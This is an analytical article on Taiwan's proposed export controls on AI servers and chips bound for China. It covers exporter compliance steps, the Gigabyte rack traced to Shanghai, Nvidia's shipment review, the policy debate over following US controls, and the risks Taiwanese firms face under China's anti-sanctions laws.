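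Repairs and testing would also become harder. The Ministry of Economic Affairs currently asks for fewer documents when a company temporarily sends SHTC to a non-restricted region for repair, testing or an exhibition. A Taiwanese company would no longer qualify for this if it sent an AI server to its own factory in Suzhou for a month of tests. But if the company had an approved compliance program and applied for a three-year permit, its head office could supply the end-use assurance for the factory, and it would not have to submit the transaction documents.

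### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

Gigabyte has already had to explain how one of its machines apparently reached China. On November 27, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data center had installed a Gigabyte rack containing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg's reporters found the rack's serial number in Chinese documents and traced it to Gigabyte through a public warranty database.

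Gigabyte said two days later that the serial number belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. At a press conference on November 30, the company said it had not yet confirmed that the rack was in Shanghai and did not know how it could have got there. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Gigabyte believed it had since sent the same customer small quantities of other equipment. The company promised to stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of their agreement.

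Gigabyte said it required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers and told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. The company also said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

If Gigabyte's account is right, the company did not know the rack would go on to China, so the planned offense would not have covered its sale. A customer's written promise helps the seller show good faith and gives it grounds to cut off the customer for breaking it, but the seller cannot use the promise to find out where the machine is a year later.

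Gigabyte also said it had a permit to export the rack, but it is unclear which government issued it. Newtalk does not name the issuing authority, while DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) says the permit was American. An American license would be somewhat surprising, because BIS did not generally require one for genuine Malaysian buyers until November 2026.

If the permit was Taiwanese, the ministry was probably already treating such racks as SHTC, and the plan would change less for the industry than Kung's remarks suggest.

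### Taking an order through the checks

If the plan were in force and a Taiwanese brand received an order for 40 B300 servers from a data center operator in Johor, Malaysia, the company would first have to classify the product. Server makers often sell the same chassis with different chips, so staff should check the exact configuration in the order, not just the model name. A B300 is easy to classify. For a chip near the threshold, the company would need performance figures from the chip's designer and might want the trade agency's opinion before signing a contract.

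Next, the company screens the buyer, its owners, the end user and the freight company against Taiwan's Entity List. It should also check the US lists, and repeat the search shortly before the servers leave. On November 23, for example, BIS added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, to the US Entity List. A seller that checked only when it took an order in October would have missed the change.

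Reuters reported that shipping records show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary bought Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

The company then has to find out whether the buyer can use the servers. Nvidia's eight-chip B300 system draws about 14 kilowatts, so 40 similar machines need about 560 kilowatts, not counting cooling. By the same calculation, the 130 servers in the Keelung case would need about 1.8 megawatts, more than the data center could supply, according to prosecutors. The company can ask for the data center's electricity contract, send an engineer to the site and ask which customers will rent the computing power.

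Now suppose the site in Johor has only 200 kilowatts available, enough for 14 servers. The company should put the whole order on hold, including the 14 servers the site can power. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a second building, and the sale can continue if the buyer proves that the building exists and has power. If the buyer instead asks the company to send the other 26 servers to a freight warehouse, the company should refuse the order.

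Somebody outside the sales team should make that decision, because a salesperson could lose a commission. Once an employee has noticed the missing electricity, the company can no longer say that nobody knew, and an internal message about the problem could become a prosecutor's best evidence of intent.

If the answers are satisfactory, the company applies for a permit. For a new Malaysian customer, the permit would normally last six months, and the company cannot extend it. The sale now needs a US license too, and the company would do better to get that first, because the Taiwanese permit could expire while BIS was still considering the application.

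The company has to keep its records for five years, and officials can ask it where the goods eventually went. Good records would include the serial number of every server, proof of delivery and notes from the site visit.

Manufacturers can also use serial numbers to detect diverted servers. If reporters could trace a rack through a warranty database, the manufacturer's repair department should be able to notice when a server sold to a customer in Johor needs a part in Shanghai. The manufacturer would then have a strong reason to halt that customer's next delivery.

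### Whether to get an approved compliance program

Large exporters would gain the most from an approved compliance program, mainly because of the permit waiver for the United States and Japan. Companies without a program can get that waiver only for goods worth less than NT$300,000. A single AI server in the Keelung case was worth at least NT$9 million, far above that limit.

An assembler that sends most of its servers to American data centers could therefore avoid most of its permit applications and cover many of its other customers with one three-year permit. A trading company that exports ten servers a year would benefit much less and might prefer to apply for each sale.

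A program's training, screening and approval records could also help a company show that it had supervised its staff properly, the defense that Gigaipc failed to establish.

However, a company loses its approved status if it breaks the SHTC export rules, and the regulations make no exception for minor violations. One unauthorized shipment to China could leave a company without the waiver it relies on for its American business. Large exporters might therefore spend more on compliance than the risk of a NT$3 million fine alone would justify.

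### Delays caused by the American rules

The delays in Southeast Asia began with the license requirements in the November BIS rule. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, says Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply.

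品傳媒 reports that Nikkei Asia found at least two server makers that had paused deliveries to the region. One had stopped accepting orders from new customers there. Taiwanese makers were also rechecking customers and delivery sites, and some were turning away small buyers they did not know. Companies that mainly serve large American cloud providers had less to worry about.

Gigabyte is among the companies affected. 商傳媒, citing the Taipei Times, reports that it has paused some server orders for Southeast Asia, which accounts for 20% to 25% of its server business. Gigabyte largely confirmed the pause at its November 30 briefing. It said it would help customers apply for US licenses and ship only after they had them. Newtalk's account of the briefing doesn't give Southeast Asia's share, but it says Gigabyte's sales are spread fairly evenly across its main regions, which is consistent with the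 20% to 25% figure.

If all of Gigabyte's Southeast Asian orders stopped for three months, the delay would affect 5% to 6% of its annual server sales, assuming steady sales through the year. The actual effect should be smaller, because only some orders are on hold and Gigabyte can send the stock to customers that already have licenses. High demand makes the stock easier to redirect. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026) reports that Rock Hsu, president of the electronics group Kinpo, expects AI servers to remain in short supply for one to two years. Gigabyte still expects strong growth in 2027.

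Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are still assessing what the American rule means for their supply chains and delivery times, according to 商傳媒.

For an honest sale to a country such as Malaysia, Taiwan's plan would at most add a Taiwanese permit, if AI servers do not already need one. It would not make the sale a crime or require a US license. The Taiwanese and US systems could still slow down the same order, because a company would have to satisfy both governments.

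### Nvidia's review of shipments in Taiwan

On December 4 Nvidia said it was re-evaluating "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" to see whether they complied with US rules. The review also covers possible effects on Nvidia's accounts and financial controls, according to Morningstar's *Taiwan Stocks Fall After Nvidia Says Re-Evaluating Shipments* (2026), a Dow Jones story. Nvidia did not name any customers, and its wording could refer to deliveries to Taiwanese companies, exports from Taiwan or both.

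Two days later, the Taiwanese news site NOWnews cited a foreign media report that Nvidia had asked assemblers including Compal and Asus to pause shipments, and that even approved orders would need another review. Asus said its server business and deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules. Compal said that reports of disruption were untrue and that its operations were normal. As EconoTimes reported them, neither answer rules out a hold on particular orders. Nvidia's quarterly report, due by December 9, may give more detail.

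The review concerns American law, so it is not evidence that companies have begun preparing for Taiwan's new offense. But its findings might interest Taiwanese investigators, because prosecutors could already bring charges like those in Keelung if Nvidia discovers that a shipment went to China with false documents.

In July, Super Micro told customers in its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) that the authorities had confirmed it was not a target of the Keelung investigation and that it was giving them information. *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia privately told Taiwanese officials it disagreed with the charges against its employee in the case. Nvidia also asked TSMC for advice, but TSMC declined to help.

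## The dispute over following American controls

Taiwanese supporters of the plan say it would keep powerful hardware away from China, which threatens the island, and make smuggling through Taiwan riskier. Critics say Taiwan would be carrying out American policy and hurting its own industry. Beijing makes the same complaint in harsher terms, and China could use its own laws to punish Taiwanese companies for complying.

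### The case for the plan

Chung Chia-pin, the DPP legislator who questioned Kung in June, bases his argument mainly on Taiwan's own security. According to SETN, he told the June 17 budget meeting that no country was more hostile to Taiwan than China, yet Taiwan did not control chip exports there. He said Washington restricted sales to China as a whole, while Taiwan had singled out Huawei and SMIC. He also asked whether Taiwan had acted on American intelligence when it made arrests in the Super Micro affair. The ministry said only that it had been cooperating with the United States.

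Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim made a similar argument in July 2025, after the government put Huawei and SMIC on its Entity list. According to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Aims to Ensure Its Security With Tech Export Controls* (2025), Hsiao said export controls were meant to keep others from using Taiwanese technology against Taiwan's security. Hsiao also called the conversation between governments and businesses "very challenging," which suggests that some companies needed persuading.

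Lai Chung-chiang, who leads the civic group Economic Democracy Union, joined Chung at a press conference on June 26. He cited a 2021 Washington Post report about a Chinese supercomputer that used TSMC chips and helped simulate missiles for the country's military. The economics minister at the time responded by offering companies training in export rules, which Lai considered far too weak, Newtalk reported. The plan would cover a similar sale today only if the ministry defined "advanced chips" broadly enough.

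Lai also said that people still smuggle chips because the penalties are so light. He blamed the 2012 decision to stop treating China as a restricted region for most goods, and said the head of the trade bureau made the change for the sake of a services trade agreement with Beijing. Officials gave other reasons at the time. Lai was a leading opponent of the agreement, so his account of their motives needs more support than he offered. But the criticism was not purely partisan, because Lai and Chung also faulted the four trade chiefs who have served since Chung's own party took power in 2016 for not closing the gap.

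Other supporters stress Taiwan's reputation. *Taiwan Ramps Up Tech Export Controls as Security Pressures Mount* (2025), a Modern Diplomacy commentary on the 18 additions the ministry proposed that November, says tighter controls strengthen Taiwan's position as a responsible supplier. It notes that Taiwan follows the Wassenaar Arrangement voluntarily to keep its credibility with Western partners.

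In a report on exports and investment in China, Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan (監察院), gives a blunter reason for following American controls. It says that much of Taiwan's chip technology originally came from the United States, so Washington might retaliate if it believed Taiwan was helping China's technology advance. The Control Yuan opened its investigation after Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip factories. Its argument depends on what American officials believe, so it would hold even if AI servers posed no danger to Taiwan.

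### Whether Taiwan gives up its own judgment

If Taiwan copies American controls, officials in Washington will in effect decide what Taiwanese companies may sell to China. Those officials answer to American voters and have no duty to consider jobs in Hsinchu or Taiwan's relations with Beijing.

Taiwan's existing controls already follow rules it did not write, those of the Wassenaar Arrangement. This only partly answers the objection, because Wassenaar members must agree on their lists, while the United States can change its own list alone and without warning.

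Wang Tsai-yi, a researcher at the Taiwanese think tank Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, proposed a middle course in August 2026. Wang said Taiwan should review the companies and organizations that Washington put on its export control list before 2022 and use the results to fill gaps in its own controls (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026). Wang opposed adopting every American designation automatically.

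Huawei and SMIC show why older listings matter. The United States listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, according to The Diplomat, but Taiwan waited until June 2025, about six years after the Huawei listing. By then Washington had been telling Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, and President Lai's government reached that conclusion itself before it acted, the Taipei Times reported.

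Suppose the US Entity List contains one Chinese company that supplied a missile laboratory and another that sold cameras for police surveillance in Xinjiang. Under Wang's approach, Taiwanese officials could quickly list the first company because of its military work. For the second, they would have to consider whether it threatened Taiwan's security or whether another purpose in the Foreign Trade Act justified listing it. A listing would be easier to defend in a Taiwanese court if officials gave their own reasons for it than if they only cited the US listing.

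Wang's proposal concerns buyers, so it would not replace a control on AI server exports to all of China. The ministry could, however, apply the same method to goods by checking whether each American threshold suits Taiwan. Reviews would take time, and a buyer could keep ordering until its review ended. Taiwan could reduce that risk by requiring permits for buyers under review.

### Whether the plan harms Taiwan's main industry

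Taiwanese media raised concerns about costs to companies as soon as Bloomberg reported the plan in June. The United Daily News quoted industry insiders who said the plan was "bound to increase corporate compliance costs," according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). The financial news site cnyes warned that further limits on the Chinese market could affect companies that make chips and assemble servers. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, chose critical coverage, but the concern about compliance costs is reasonable because even honest exporters would have to check their customers more carefully.

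Global Times also quoted Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who predicted "catastrophic consequences" for Taiwan's chip industry, but the newspaper's own figures do not support this. It reported that clients in mainland China provided 7% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That share covers all chips, including many that would probably fall below an AI threshold. If the plan stopped a tenth of those sales, TSMC would lose 0.7% of its revenue. American rules already block most of the sales that a matching Taiwanese threshold would cover.

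A more serious worry is that controls encourage China to make its own chips and eventually compete with Taiwan. After the Huawei and SMIC listings, The Diplomat (2025) argued that direct restrictions by Taiwan would give China another incentive to become self-sufficient. It also doubted that Taiwan could cut off the supply completely, because China had previously used intermediaries and shell companies to get around restrictions.

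Taiwan's plan would probably add little to China's incentive to develop its own chips. China has faced American limits on advanced AI chips since 2022, and its own government has restricted imports of the H200, which Washington was willing to license. Chinese chipmakers would have strong official support even without Taiwan's plan. The objection would be stronger if Taiwan restricted older or weaker chips that the United States still allows.

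The plan would cost Taiwan's companies sales to China, but without it the United States might impose new tariffs or tighter licensing on Taiwan, which could cost them far more. The Control Yuan's warning about retaliation is therefore also an economic argument for the plan, although nobody knows how likely retaliation is.

### If Washington loosens its rules

Taiwan could make unlicensed exports a crime just as the United States becomes more willing to sell. BIS relaxed its policy on chips such as the H200 in January 2026. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that BIS also stopped adding names to the US Entity List for a long period after October 2025. CSIS warned that a list loses value when it stops growing, because smugglers keep moving to new intermediaries.

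Some members of Congress think American controls already have gaps. In a July letter to BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator complained that BIS had created loopholes by rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration rule on AI chip exports worldwide. The senator said one loophole, in the customer checks that chip factories must carry out, was still open.

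But American policy has moved in more than one direction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for selling American AI technology to allied countries and for stronger enforcement against diversion, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). In November 2026, BIS tightened its rules on remote access and Southeast Asia and again added names to the US Entity List.

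Taiwan could respond to a looser American policy by changing its own notice, much as it did in 2012. The law would allow this, but it might be politically difficult. Fourteen years after the 2012 change, Lai and Chung were still criticizing the officials who had relaxed the controls on China, and any minister who did so again could expect the same criticism. Loosening the controls would be harder still if the legislature wrote them into the Foreign Trade Act, as Chung wants.

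If Taiwan mainly wants to satisfy Washington, it has little reason to block a sale that Washington has licensed. If AI chips in Chinese hands endanger Taiwan, an American license does not remove the danger, and Taiwan might have good grounds to stay stricter. Chung's arguments point toward stricter controls, while Kung's emphasis on commitments in the trade agreement points toward following Washington's licensing decisions. The government can give both reasons as long as American controls remain strict, but it would have to choose between them if Washington approved a chip that Taiwan's security officials considered dangerous.

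Having stricter controls than the United States could also leave Taiwan alone in a dispute with Beijing. If the United States loosened its rules as part of a deal with China, Chinese officials could point to Taiwan as the remaining obstacle, and Taiwan would have to defend a control it had presented as a shared obligation.

### Chips as a political weapon

Taiwan's controls on chip exports to South Africa in September 2025 gave critics a good example of what they fear. Taipei announced the curbs during a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there, then reversed course two days later, the Taipei Times reported.

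Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponize semiconductors. But in November 2025 Lin said chip export controls were still "among the options under assessment" for use in diplomacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Lin hoped not to need them but said Taiwan would have to respond if other governments harmed its interests.

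The China plan has a stronger security justification than restricting chips over an office in Pretoria, because the Chinese military could use AI servers in a conflict with Taiwan. A threshold based on processing power would reflect that concern by exempting ordinary chips. The controls could also address a specific problem, the kind of smuggling alleged in the Keelung case.

The South African episode still weakens Taiwan's case, because a government that has used chip controls in a diplomatic quarrel will have more trouble convincing others that its next control is only about security. Taiwan could make its case more believable by publishing the technical reasons for its thresholds. It could also approve harmless exports to China under the same rules, which would show that officials judged each sale on its risks.

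Taiwan would also become a less predictable supplier if it used such controls often. Customers that feared a sudden cutoff could look for chips elsewhere, although few other companies can make the most advanced ones. The quick reversal suggests the government understood some of these drawbacks, but it may also have had diplomatic reasons to back down.

### Beijing's position

China's government regards Taiwan as part of its territory and presents the plan as an attempt by the DPP to win American support for independence. On June 17, Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for the State Council's Taiwan Affairs Office, said the first reports of the plan, if true, would show that the "DPP authorities" were "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling across the Strait," according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports*.

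Chen Binhua accused the DPP of trying to misuse the courts to disrupt supply chains. Chen said the plan would violate market principles, limit the growth of Taiwan's chip industry and speed up the loss of its advantages. In the same statement, Chen invited Taiwanese companies to invest on the mainland and promised them a stable and open environment. In Xinhua's account, Chen did not announce any countermeasure.

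The language resembled Beijing's reaction to the Huawei and SMIC listings a year earlier. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said then that the DPP was "kneeling" to the United States and would only harm Taiwan. In June 2026 Global Times cited a mainland Chinese expert who similarly warned that the DPP was using Taiwan's chip industry as a "certificate of loyalty" to please Washington.

Beijing has a point about American influence, since Kung himself tied the plan to a trade agreement with the United States. But it leaves out the security concerns that Chung and other Taiwanese supporters raise independently. Its appeal to market principles is also hard to reconcile with China's export bans and limits on H200 imports.

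### Caught between two laws

Since 2021, China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has forbidden organizations and individuals to carry out or help carry out foreign states' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organizations. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue the business responsible in a Chinese court. The government can also deny visas, freeze assets in China and ban transactions with people or organizations it has targeted.

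China added rules in April 2026 that Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, described at a university seminar as rules against foreign sanctions that reach beyond China's borders. Wu said they gave Beijing legal tools to retaliate against countries that block its access to key products, according to 商傳媒. AI chips would count as key products.

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker has a factory in Suzhou, and a Shanghai company orders 20 B300 servers from the server maker's head office in Taipei. The table shows the possible consequences of each decision if Taiwan's plan were in force and the server maker had neither a Taiwanese permit nor a US license.

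| Company's decision | Taiwan and the United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ship the servers | A crime in Taiwan and a violation of American rules | No apparent breach of the rules against foreign sanctions |
| Refuse because of American rules | Complies with both | The buyer could sue, and the government could take countermeasures |
| Refuse because of Taiwanese rules | Complies with both | Less clear, because Beijing does not recognize Taiwan as a foreign state |
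| Refuse for a genuine business reason, such as a shortage | Complies with both | Lowest risk, if the company can support the explanation |

The third case could matter because Chinese officials could argue that Taiwan was only carrying out American measures, and that a company obeying Taiwan's rules was therefore helping to enforce foreign ones. The more closely Taiwan copied the US rules, the easier that argument would be to make. A list based on Taiwan's own reasons might give companies a better answer in a Chinese court, although judges there would be unlikely to accept Taiwan's authority to impose it.

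The factory in Suzhou makes the company vulnerable to a Chinese judgment, which a server maker with no staff or property in China could ignore more easily. The company might have to choose between breaking Taiwanese law and risking its Chinese assets. Most managers would refuse the order if they faced a possible prison term in Taiwan.

Employees could face a similar conflict. Wu warned that Taiwanese engineers in Shanghai and other Chinese cities could be at greater risk of enforcement and of restrictions on leaving China. For example, an engineer repairing servers in Shanghai might find one that their employer sold to a customer in Malaysia. The head office in Taipei would need to know so it could stop supplying that customer. But if the engineer reports the serial number and the Chinese user loses access to spare parts, Chinese officials could accuse the engineer of helping to enforce foreign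 restrictions.

An engineer who instead helped the user order more servers from Taiwan could be a party to the offense there. Taiwan might still be able to prosecute the engineer in Shanghai, because the export would take place in Taiwan.

Some engineers may also have trouble leaving China for unrelated reasons. DIGITIMES's *From free flow to tight control* (2026) reported in August that China was preparing stricter exit controls on key technical workers, as governments increasingly treated technical talent as a national security matter. It is uncertain how such controls would apply to Taiwanese citizens. Wu described a risk and did not report an arrest, and Taiwanese companies could not judge how serious the risk was until they saw how Chinese authorities enforced the April rules.

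### Whether China has retaliated

On July 9, 2025, before the plan, China's commerce ministry put eight Taiwanese organizations on its export control list and banned sales of dual-use items to them. This was China's clearest recent trade measure against Taiwanese organizations. The eight were the first organizations on the list from outside the United States, according to CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises companies on trade controls. CISTEC warned that the ban could also affect products made in other countries with Chinese materials or parts.

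The eight included Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation, which builds military aircraft. Its largest shareholder is Taiwan's economics ministry, which had listed Huawei and SMIC a month earlier. The timing makes retaliation plausible, but the targets worked in aerospace and shipbuilding, so Beijing may have been responding to Taiwan's military programs instead.

China used the same list again on June 22, 2026, less than two weeks after Bloomberg first reported Taiwan's plan. Hsiao (2026), in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*, reported that the commerce ministry had added ten American organizations and barred anyone from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to them. Because all ten were American, the listing is poor evidence that China was retaliating against Taiwan over AI chips.

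There is no clear evidence that China has punished Taiwan specifically for the plan. 商傳媒's report of December 7 discussed legal risks for Taiwanese companies and engineers but did not mention any such punishment. Beijing may have less reason to act while the controls are only a proposal, and for now a threat could be more useful to it than a measure that hurt Taiwanese investors in China.

Publishing a final list would give Beijing a more definite target. The list could come at a tense time, because the trade truce between the United States and China is due to expire on January 10, 2027, and arrangements on critical minerals on January 27. If China restricted exports to Taiwanese companies that month, it could be hard to tell whether Beijing was responding to Taipei, Washington or both.
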